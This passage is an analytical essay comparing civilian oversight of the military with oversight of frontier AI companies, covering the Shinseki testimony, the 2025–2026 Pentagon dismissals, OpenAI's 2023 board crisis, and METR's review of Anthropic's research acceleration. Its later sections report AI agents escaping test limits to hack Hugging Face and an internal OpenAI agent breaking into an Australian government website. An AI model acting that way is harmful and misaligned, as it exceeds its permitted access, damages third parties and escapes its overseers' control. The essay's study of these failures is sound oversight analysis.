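A larger civilian staff would not necessarily do what its leader wants, either. Alves Pimenta describes how Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, tried to group the 32 units that reported to him under two under secretaries. His civilian bureaucracy stalled, and he reduced the number only to 25. A secretary who uses civilian experts to check the officers therefore needs a way to check those experts too.

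### Control without knowledge in India

Civilians have held the leadership and staff posts in India's defense ministry for decades. In a study summarized in *The fulcrum of democratic civilian control*, Anit Mukherjee calls the result "strong, but uninformed bureaucratic control" and reports that some of these civilians dismiss officers' advice. The bureaucrats control the money and hold the administrative power, while the armed forces run operations, military education and defense planning largely by themselves. An official can block a purchase but may not be able to judge whether the plan behind it makes sense.

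India responded by creating a Department of Military Affairs inside the defense ministry and staffing it with officers, rather than by training its civilians in defense. That gave the military a larger role in administration, but Mukherjee thinks it may do little to bring civilians and officers together. The American civilian staff is better placed to question the military than the Indian one because its officials have legal authority to review military plans.

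### Can a retired general do the job?

A president can also try to close the knowledge gap by choosing a former general as secretary of defense. Congress has tried to limit this since it created the post in 1947. It first required former career officers to wait ten years after leaving active duty. It reduced the wait to seven years in 2008, then restored the ten-year wait for generals and admirals at the end of 2021.

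Congress has waived the rule three times. In 1950, during the Korean War, it let Harry Truman appoint George Marshall, the army's chief of staff in the Second World War, but declared that it did not want such appointments to become a habit. It next waived the rule in January 2017 for Mattis, who had been retired for less than four years, and then in January 2021 for Lloyd Austin, the former commander in Iraq, who had been retired for less than five.

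A retired general can tell when a briefing has skipped the difficult part and knows which officers to call for a second opinion. The general's rank may also give the president political cover, as General James Cartwright's did for Obama.

But a secretary who already knows the military's answer may be less likely to question it. A former general may also prefer the company and methods of the military staff, which leaves the civilian staff with less to do. If presidents keep choosing generals, serving officers may start behaving like candidates for political office. Lindsay Cohn, a political scientist, told senators in 2021 that calling a recently retired general uniquely qualified for the post encourages people to think that officers are more competent and trustworthy than civilians.

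When the commission reported, Reed recalled in *Opening Statement by Ranking Member Reed at SASC Hearing on National Defense* that the committee had also held a hearing on civilian control before Mattis's nomination. Eliot Cohen testified at that hearing in favor of a waiver, mainly because he thought Mattis would restrain Donald Trump. He opposed one for Austin four years later. Kathleen Hicks, who had also supported Mattis's waiver, was on the commission that found civilian voices muted during his second year. She later served as Austin's deputy.

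The three cases don't settle the argument. Marshall had been secretary of state before he took over the Pentagon, so he was not a typical retired officer, and he supported Truman's decision to dismiss Douglas MacArthur. Mattis fits the critics' fears best, although according to the 2018 testimony the decline began before his time. Joe Biden still overruled his generals on Afghanistan three months after Austin's appointment. A retired general is probably less of a risk when the president has firm views and the secretary has a strong civilian staff. Otherwise, the president may hear much the same advice from the secretary as from the chiefs.

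### The cuts that began in 2025

In February 2025 the Defense Department announced that it expected to cut its civilian workforce by 5 to 8 percent, starting with a hiring freeze and the removal of about 5,400 recently hired or promoted employees. A senior official told reporters the next month that this meant roughly 50,000 to 60,000 jobs. The lower figure is about nineteen times the size of the secretary's office in 2013. Most of the department's civilians repair ships, treat patients, run bases and pay bills, so it is hard to tell from the total whether the department will still have civilians who can question a war plan.

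Changes to two small offices matter more for that purpose. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, which had compared the long-term strengths of the United States and its rivals since the 1970s. He also asked for a plan to rebuild it around the administration's priorities. In May he cut the office that oversees the testing of new weapons from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. Hegseth said the testing office duplicated work done elsewhere and the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

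The White House was also reducing its own staff. In May 2025 it put more than 100 people at the National Security Council on leave, according to press reports. Officials on the council's staff had written the first papers proposing the surge in Iraq.

It is hard to prove that these offices needed so many people. GAO found in 2015 that none of the Pentagon headquarters it reviewed had a systematic way to determine how many staff they needed, and the secretary of defense had already ordered a 20 percent cut in headquarters budgets in 2013. A smaller staff might do better if it dropped routine paperwork and kept its best analysts. But the testing office had a narrow job that others can't easily do, because the services running the tests usually want the weapons to pass. Enthoven urged Congress in the 1980s to strengthen independent evaluation in the secretary's office for this reason. With half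 as many people to examine the results, a secretary will probably have to rely more on what the services report.

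## Does civilian pressure silence honest advice?

A secretary of defense who relies on the services' own reports needs officers who will pass on bad news. But the secretary and the president influence whether those officers are promoted and keep their jobs. An officer who thinks a plan will fail may therefore have a career reason to say nothing, and a leader who knows little about war may not notice that the officer is holding back.

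Suppose 30 percent of the plans that reach a leader have a serious flaw, and the reviewing officer always spots it. If the officer reports 90 percent of the flaws, a plan that draws no objection has about a 4 percent chance of being flawed. If fear cuts the reporting rate to 40 percent, that chance rises to about 20 percent. The leader then hears objections to 12 percent of plans, down from 27 percent, and might conclude that planning has improved.

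A leader can ask for candor, as Kennedy did after the Bay of Pigs, but officers will watch what happens to colleagues who speak candidly.

### What happened to General Shinseki

On 25 February 2003, less than a month before the invasion of Iraq, the heads of the four services testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Carl Levin asked General Eric Shinseki, the head of the army and a former commander of peacekeepers in Bosnia, how large an occupation force Iraq would require. Shinseki said it would probably take about what the United States had already mobilized, "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers," according to a news report reposted by Global Policy Forum. He left the exact number to General Tommy Franks, the regional commander. Giggenheim (2003) reported for the Associated Press that Shinseki based his estimate on Iraq's size and on ethnic tensions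 that could lead to other problems.

Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told a House committee that such estimates were "wildly off the mark." He found it hard to conceive that keeping the peace would take more troops than winning the war. He also expected Iraqis to greet the Americans as liberators, which would reduce the number of troops needed. Donald Rumsfeld called the idea of needing so many troops "far off the mark." Neither man named Shinseki, whose spokesman said the general stood by his estimate.

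Wolfowitz's comparison was a poor guide, because a small modern force can defeat an army but may be too small to police a country. Stanley McChrystal's planners in Afghanistan later started from a ratio of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 people. For Iraq's population of about 25 million, that would have meant 500,000 soldiers and police, including Iraqis. A Pentagon war game in 1999 had also predicted a need for hundreds of thousands of troops, according to the Center for Public Integrity, but only 148,000 were eventually sent. The army's official history found that they were enough to destroy Saddam Hussein's regime but not to replace it with the kind of state the United States wanted.

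Rumsfeld conceded of Gen. Shinseki at a 2006 briefing that "it turns out he was right," according to a transcript quoted by AlterNet (2008), but added that the commanders had not asked for more troops. They may have agreed with Rumsfeld, or they may have known what answer he wanted. More troops might not have been enough. No Left Turns' *Gen. Shinseki, the Silence of the Generals* (2008) argues that the army was as wrong as the civilians about what the troops would have to do after the invasion.

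Shinseki served his full term as chief of staff, from 1999 to 11 June 2003, and left active duty that August, according to the White House's *Secretary Eric K. Shinseki*. A report on the February hearing, Government Executive's *Service chiefs say troops 'stressed' by mounting demands* (2003), already described him as four months from retiring. Many people nonetheless believe that Rumsfeld fired him for his testimony. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president, said in a 2004 debate that the administration had retired him for it. WHYY's *A fond salute to fall guy Eric Shinseki* says that Bush and Rumsfeld sped up his retirement and boycotted the ceremony, but HuffPost's *Unknown Unknowns* reports that Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz asked to speak at it and that Shinseki's side refused them twice.

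Rumsfeld had weakened Shinseki before the testimony, though. In the spring of 2002, more than a year before Shinseki's term ended, Rumsfeld's office let it be known that General Jack Keane would succeed him, according to the Southeast Missourian. Rumsfeld and Shinseki had clashed over how to modernize the army and over a weapon that Rumsfeld had canceled. Keane later turned the job down, and Rumsfeld chose a retired general over the serving ones, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Rumsfeld Taps Retired General for Army Chief* (2003).

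Rumsfeld fired the army's civilian secretary, Thomas White, in the spring of 2003, after Shinseki's testimony. White later said he had defended it to Wolfowitz, but he was also in trouble over his past as an Enron executive, so his dismissal is not clear evidence that he was punished for candor.

Shinseki had little to lose when he testified, so his frankness is a poor guide to what a younger general hoping for promotion would have done. Younger generals saw two senior civilians publicly dismiss his estimate. If they also believed he lost his job over it, that false belief could have discouraged them from speaking frankly.

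### The dismissals of 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump fired General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, in February 2025, about 16 months into a four-year term. By September 2026, the *Washington Post* had counted more than two dozen top officers dismissed under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026). Of the service chiefs Hegseth inherited, only those of the Marine Corps and the Space Force were still serving.

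Cook (2026), in *Hegseth fires top military planner*, and Axios' *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (2026) list most of the departures. Five of them show how varied the reasons were:

| Officer and post | Removed | Official reason | Reported background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | February 2025 | "Not the right man for the moment" | Hegseth had accused him of promoting diversity policies |
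| Timothy Haugh, National Security Agency and Cyber Command | April 2025 | None | The activist Laura Loomer had urged Trump to fire him |
| Jeffrey Kruse, Defense Intelligence Agency | August 2025 | None | His agency's assessment of strikes on Iran had angered Trump |
| Randy George, head of the army | April 2026 | None | He had wanted to discuss Hegseth's interference in army promotions |
| Brett Sylvia, chief planner for the Joint Chiefs | October 2026 | None | Anonymous sources cited leaks or a lack of confidence |

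Kruse's removal has the clearest connection to professional advice. His agency's early assessment of the June 2025 American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites cast doubt on Trump's claim that the strikes had obliterated them. Someone leaked the assessment, and Axios' *The other regime change* (2026) describes the political trouble that followed. Trump or Hegseth may have blamed Kruse for the finding, the leak or something else. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a "loyalty test," according to Axios' *The growing list of military ousters under Trump 2.0* (2025).

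George's dispute with Hegseth was over personnel, not war plans. The Daily Beast, citing the *New York Times*, reports that two weeks before George was removed, Hegseth refused to meet him about four officers whom Hegseth wanted off a promotion list. Hegseth fired George and two other generals only a few weeks into the war with Iran, and the Pentagon gave TIME (2026) no reason for the removals.

Breaking Defense reports that Hegseth had promised to purge officers who carried out orders related to the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and that those with ties to Lloyd Austin also seemed vulnerable. Punishing officers for past assignments could do more than discourage honest advice, because officers who expect the next president to punish them for obeying the current one have a reason to obey halfheartedly.

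The administration's main defense is that a president may choose advisers he trusts. This argument is most persuasive for the chairman, who advises the president but commands no troops. Trump would have gained little from Brown's candor if he had been unwilling to listen to him. He chose General Dan Caine to replace Brown. Caine had held none of the senior posts the law normally requires, but a president may waive that rule in the national interest (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

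The defense is weaker for the head of an intelligence agency, because Congress and military commanders also rely on the agency's findings. The president also may not always have made the choice. Raw Story's *Trump privately apologized for Hegseth axing top general after GOP senator's earful* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Trump apologized to a senator after Hegseth removed a four-star general without explanation.

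Hegseth also wants fewer generals. In September 2026 he said the Pentagon had eliminated about one in five generals and admirals by firing them or abolishing their posts, according to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department"*. Wanting fewer generals can explain the abolished posts, but not the removal of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the army, who were both replaced.

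Five former secretaries of defense, including James Mattis, called the Pentagon firings reckless and asked Congress to hold hearings, according to The BL:UF's *Five Former Defense Secretaries — Including Trump's Own — Call the Pentagon Firings "Reckless"* (2026).

### Failure or unwelcome advice?

The civilian leaders Eliot Cohen holds up as models replaced generals freely, and in 2006 he complained to President George W. Bush that no general in Iraq had been removed for ineffectiveness. Lincoln dismissed commanders who had lost battles or failed to pursue a beaten enemy, and other officers could see why. None of the official reasons in the table mentions a failed operation.

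The two grounds can overlap, because bad advice is itself a failure. But a leader who lacks expertise may have trouble telling a wrong forecast from an unwelcome one. Even a good analyst is sometimes wrong, so the leader would need to compare several forecasts with later events. Early damage assessments are especially hard to judge because better evidence usually arrives later.

To help work out why a colleague lost a job, officers can look at what happened to others who gave the same advice. George Casey opposed sending more troops to Iraq, and Bush replaced him as commander there but made him head of the army. Churchill promoted Alan Brooke after they argued over VICTOR, an anti-invasion exercise. Both cases suggested that an officer could disagree and still advance.

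The wording of the reason for a dismissal also matters. When Hegseth removed Vice Admiral Shoshana Chatfield from her NATO post, the Pentagon cited "a loss of confidence in her ability to lead," which could mean almost anything. The allegation against Sylvia is more specific. CBS News' *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner* cites an official who said that Sylvia had leaked classified information about two wars and failed three polygraph tests, and that the Justice Department had the case. Polygraphs are unreliable and the official was anonymous, but an investigation could produce evidence that other officers can assess.

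Punishing a proven leak can protect candid advice, because presidents will stop asking blunt questions and officers will stop answering them if they expect the exchange to appear in a newspaper. But if a leader uses leak investigations to get rid of critics, officers will become more cautious about what they put in writing.

### Are officers holding back?

No published survey appears to compare how candidly American officers gave advice before and after February 2025. Most of the evidence is warnings from people with relevant experience. *The Perils of Politicizing the Military* (Abbot, Allen, Caldera, Casey and colleagues, 2025) warns that politicization could weaken national security decisions. *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that officers must be able to challenge questionable orders without fearing retaliation.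 The Bulwark's *Donald Trump, Gen. Kruse, and the Perils of Yes Men* predicts that other officers will take the dismissals as a signal to fall in line. These predictions are reasonable, but they do not measure how much officers are holding back.

In at least one case, some senior commanders still gave unwelcome advice. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that they advised Hegseth against cutting a program meant to reduce civilian deaths, and that he cut it anyway. But such advice is probably easier to give in a poll of many commanders than alone in the secretary's office.

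NSL4A (2026) complains in *General Officers and Speaking Truth to Power, In Search of Courage* that only a few of more than 7,000 retired senior officers have publicly criticized Trump and Hegseth. The others' public silence is weak evidence about private advice, because many officers think retired generals should stay out of politics.

Friendly relations between political and military leaders are not a good measure of candor. Churchill and Brooke were on bad terms but still frank with each other. In 1965 Admiral David McDonald kept quiet about Vietnam partly because he felt indebted to Robert McNamara. Forsyth (2022) argues that poor relations between political and military leaders have produced poor American strategy since Vietnam, but a failing war also causes quarrels.

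Officers also hold back from their own superiors. *Loyalty and Dissent* (Barno and Bensahel, 2019) repeats a joke that new generals and admirals will never again have a bad meal or hear the truth. A general may therefore be honest with a civilian secretary and still pass on a report that subordinates have softened.

If the dismissals have little to do with advice, silence gives an officer little protection. But when the Pentagon gives no reason for a dismissal, officers have to guess, and they may decide it is safest not to argue with the secretary.

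### Resign, testify or keep arguing?

Officers must refuse illegal orders and obey legal ones, but it is harder to know how to respond to a legal order that seems disastrous. In an article that the National Defense University assigns to new generals and admirals, Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn advise "speaking up, not speaking out." They mean that officers should argue forcefully in private before the decision, then carry it out without taking their case to the press.

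Feaver and Kohn also oppose resigning in protest. If the head of a service threatened to resign, a president might back down to avoid a political crisis, and officers would then have a veto that voters never granted them. Later presidents would protect themselves by choosing compliant officers and consulting them only for show. Feaver and Kohn also say that some officers misread H. R. McMaster's book on Vietnam as teaching that the chiefs should have resigned in 1965.

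The dismissals since 2025 weaken one part of this argument, because if presidents already choose officers for loyalty, officers' decisions not to resign have not prevented it. The objection to a military veto still stands, and Lawfare similarly argues that courts and Congress, not officers, should stop harmful but lawful orders. Officers then need good legal advice to know which orders are lawful, but Hegseth, who had called military lawyers "roadblocks," dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force in February 2025.

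Officers who leave quietly may be misunderstood. General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the air force, retired early in 1997 because he believed the Pentagon's civilian leaders had lost confidence in him. He said nothing because he did not want to appear to be protesting, but many people thought he was. In October 2025 Admiral Alvin Holsey announced that he would leave Southern Command about two years early, weeks after its forces began attacking alleged drug boats. WBUR (2026) published an essay on whether more officers would follow his example and resign to send a message. Other accounts list him among the officers Hegseth pushed out.

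Congress gives officers a lawful way to disagree openly. Before confirming top officers, its committees make them promise under oath to give their personal professional opinions when asked. Shinseki was keeping that promise when he answered Levin. But the promise applies only if a legislator asks the right question, and Congress cannot make officers reveal what they told the president. Feaver and Kohn warn that the White House may also treat a frank answer as insubordination.

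Retired officers can speak out without risking their posts, but they may make things harder for those still serving. When several retired generals called for Rumsfeld to resign in 2006, Government Executive described it as the worst breach in civil–military relations since Truman dismissed MacArthur. A secretary who has seen this happen may start to wonder which serving officers will speak out next.

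Trust affects what civilian leaders and officers tell each other. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* argues that officers earn trust by explaining the assumptions behind their advice, and by working out options they dislike when civilians ask for them. If civilians suspect manipulation, they look for other advisers, and the officers know less about what the president is trying to do.

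The essay gives an example of silence that had little to do with fear. Its author had worked on the chiefs' staff, and before her first interagency meeting a fellow officer warned her that "these civilians just don't understand the military." White House officials then asked her reasonable questions for almost ninety minutes, and she did not answer them. Staff officers often could not comment because the secretary or the chairman had not yet approved a paper. She proposed letting them speak earlier, while civilians could still change the plan.

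## What can AI company boards and regulators find out for themselves?

A secretary of defense who distrusts a report from a base can send an inspector there. The people who oversee a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable AI models, usually have to ask the company. Its researchers know how they trained a model, what it did in testing and what they plan to build next. Directors have a legal right to ask about all this, but many governments don't and see only what companies volunteer.

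### What OpenAI's directors missed in 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's six directors still controlled the company that made ChatGPT. On 17 November four of them fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. Three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

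One of those three, the policy researcher Helen Toner, gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, replied that a law firm's review had found that the board did not fire Altman over worries about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check Toner's account against the documents.

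The directors were skilled, and one of the four, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist. He later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, much of it based on material from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The board had relied on Altman for routine information and on two of his subordinates for evidence against him. It was in much the same position as Weber's absolute monarch, who heard only from his officials and could not make them carry out his decrees.

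In 2024 OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee. Altman sat on it at first but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee can delay a release over safety concerns, and it kept that power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Kolter can follow a technical argument as well as most people at the company. But the committee had four members when he became chair, all part-time, and OpenAI's managers brief it on tests their own staff have run.

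Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no stake in the company and may choose a majority of its directors. The trust's published terms give it advance notice of some major decisions but don't provide it with inspectors. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was a trustee until 2024, when he left for the US government's AI institute. By early 2026 the trustees came mainly from charities, foreign policy and law. They are well qualified to choose good directors but would need help judging the quality of a safety test.

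### What governments may demand

The staff numbers here date from 2025, and the EU could not enforce its powers until August 2026.

| Body | Staff | Power to obtain information |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | None; tests models that companies share |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Smaller than the UK institute | None; relies on voluntary agreements |
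| EU AI Office | Over 125, many in other work | Can demand documents and access to models, and fine companies |
| California Office of Emergency Services | A general disaster agency | Receives compulsory reports of serious incidents |

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. It can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and a company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's law gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A New York law signed in December 2025 gives them 72 hours. These deadlines start when the company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened, so they do little to reveal incidents that nobody at the company has noticed.

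Britain is better equipped to test AI models than to regulate them by law. Its institute examines the most capable models before companies deploy them, according to a minister's written answer in *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026). It also builds its own tests. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models recently solved the institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no planted flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then told organizations to reassess their risks. The government had its own evidence of the models' hacking ability and did not have to rely on a company's claims.

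A test before deployment can't show what a company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) are doing inside the company. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In a letter that September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic while chairing a public research agency. Governments and companies want the same few experts, and the companies can usually pay more.

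Regulators also get expertise from independent evaluators, which test a company's models or check its claims. One of the best known is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. METR depends on AI companies for access to their models, which they let it use for free.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. It also saw data on training compute, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to its own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

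METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores, on which progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

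The headline estimate is less solid than it looks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than its rivals do, or that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which a lot of research lacks.

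Access to evidence clearly mattered. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Scores for unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another specialist, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These people had the skill to judge the evidence but had not seen it before the investigation.

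Mowshowitz thinks they should have been less surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying publicly that progress was speeding up. He was right about the direction. But companies gain from seeming far ahead, so an overseer who hears only their claims has trouble telling whether they are warnings or marketing.

### What Anthropic left out

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure about it too. Publishing it would have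 let others check METR's reasoning, but might not have resolved the uncertainty.

In late November, British members of Parliament asked to see METR's full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He argued that a reason for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

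Byrne has the better argument, although every extra reader makes a leak more likely. (The numbers in Stanley McChrystal's troop request leaked despite his precautions.) But a Commons committee has few ways to enforce a request to a company based in California. The US Congress has more, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets them side by side. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a true figure above two "plausible." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly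 two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. With an estimate of 1.97 and wide uncertainty, the odds that the company has reached two are close to even, but "not yet" sounds much firmer than that. The chiefs' phrase "fair chance" hid the odds in a similar way before the Bay of Pigs.

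In its defense, Anthropic gave METR the private version that exposed the problem. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed it by November. Cotra quotes a securities filing from early November in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

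METR had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning once that year, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, and METR objected to the small sample and the way the questions were framed. A board member could have raised the same objections after reading the survey. But a board member who hadn't seen the private estimate would have found it much harder to notice the problem with "not yet by a factor of 2."

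METR's access is growing. In October Anthropic gave it employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews (Abdullahi 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Some people want laws that place evaluators inside companies.

### The breach Australia did not notice

At about 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

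OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency's security team confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

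The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and the government took the last nine to tell its own leaders. If an OpenAI director had asked in July whether any agent had broken into a government system, the staff could honestly have said they knew of no such case in Australia.

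Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman that the company had taken "way too long." The 29-day delay is hard to excuse, because OpenAI could have sent a short warning while it was still investigating. But the government also ordered an inquiry into why its own security agencies had missed the breach. Its technicians had the skill to confirm the flaw once OpenAI had described it, but they could not reconstruct what the agent had been doing. Ministers were not confident that they knew what it had done until OpenAI briefed officials on the technical details on 22 September.

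The agent reached no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive." Because the harm was small, the breach might have fallen outside a law like California's, which defines a critical safety incident largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk. A regulator that wants early warning would also need reports of harmless cases.

### The discovery Britain could confirm

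*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the news a day later. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the US National Security Agency.

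Two days after that, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so the public cannot check how promptly they told the government.

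Governments were much better prepared for this than Australia had been for the breach. Intelligence agencies have employed mathematicians to make and break codes for generations. A specialist who has the details of an attack can usually check the mathematics without trusting the person who found it, which is much harder to do with an estimate of how fast a company's research is moving. Whitehouse did not explain how his agency had concluded that the discovery was valid, and it may have relied on American work.

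But despite their skill, the agencies did not find the weaknesses first. The companies say the weaknesses had always existed, but Whitehouse called the discovery new. The companies had unreleased models to search with, while the British agency had to wait for an ally to tell it what the companies had found.

The threat was even harder to judge for people outside the agencies. On 30 November Anthropic had announced a separate, theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards meant to replace the current ones. The two announcements were easy to confuse, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. When Whitehouse spoke, Britain was keeping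 its end-of-2030 deadline for its highest-priority systems. A member of Parliament could not tell whether the companies were being overcautious or the government too slow without details that both are keeping secret.

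## Which practices of civilian oversight would work on AI companies?

Secret details are useful only to an overseer who knows what to ask about them. Civilian leaders who handled their officers well questioned people below the top ranks, asked for odds and assumptions, requested options the officers disliked, and employed their own experts or got a second opinion. Directors and regulators could do the same with AI companies, but that is an inference from the military cases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, looks to other industries for precedents. He has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks, and The Decoder reports that he sees the American aviation regulator as a model for testing.

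The military comparison has an obvious weakness, because officers serve the state while AI researchers work for private companies. The president can promote or dismiss officers, and no rival army will hire a general who has been passed over. AI companies set their researchers' pay and make money from releasing models. A regulator can't promote those researchers and may lose its own specialists to the companies. A company's directors can replace its chief executive, but when OpenAI's directors tried to in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave.

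AI overseers do have one advantage over a president. The United States has only one army but several frontier AI companies, so a regulator can ask all the companies the same question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this kind, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. If one company already does something that another calls impractical, the regulator can ask the second to explain why it can't do the same. Comparison helps less when all the companies share a mistaken assumption.

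### Questioning staff below the top

A director could copy Clemenceau's visits to the front by spending a day a month with the engineers who test models, without their managers in the room. The director could ask which tests they had no time to run and what the summary for the board left out. These visits should be routine, because if directors talk to engineers only in a crisis, everyone will treat the conversation as an investigation.

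Outside evaluators already use some of these practices. When METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, it sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. By October 2026, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). California's frontier AI law also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and to share those reports with directors at least once a quarter.

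A company can undermine oversight visits by choosing whom the visitors meet. Researchers' financial interests are a harder problem, because many own shares in their company and a delayed release may cost them a lot of money, whereas a colonel does not get richer when an invasion goes ahead.

### Asking for odds and assumptions

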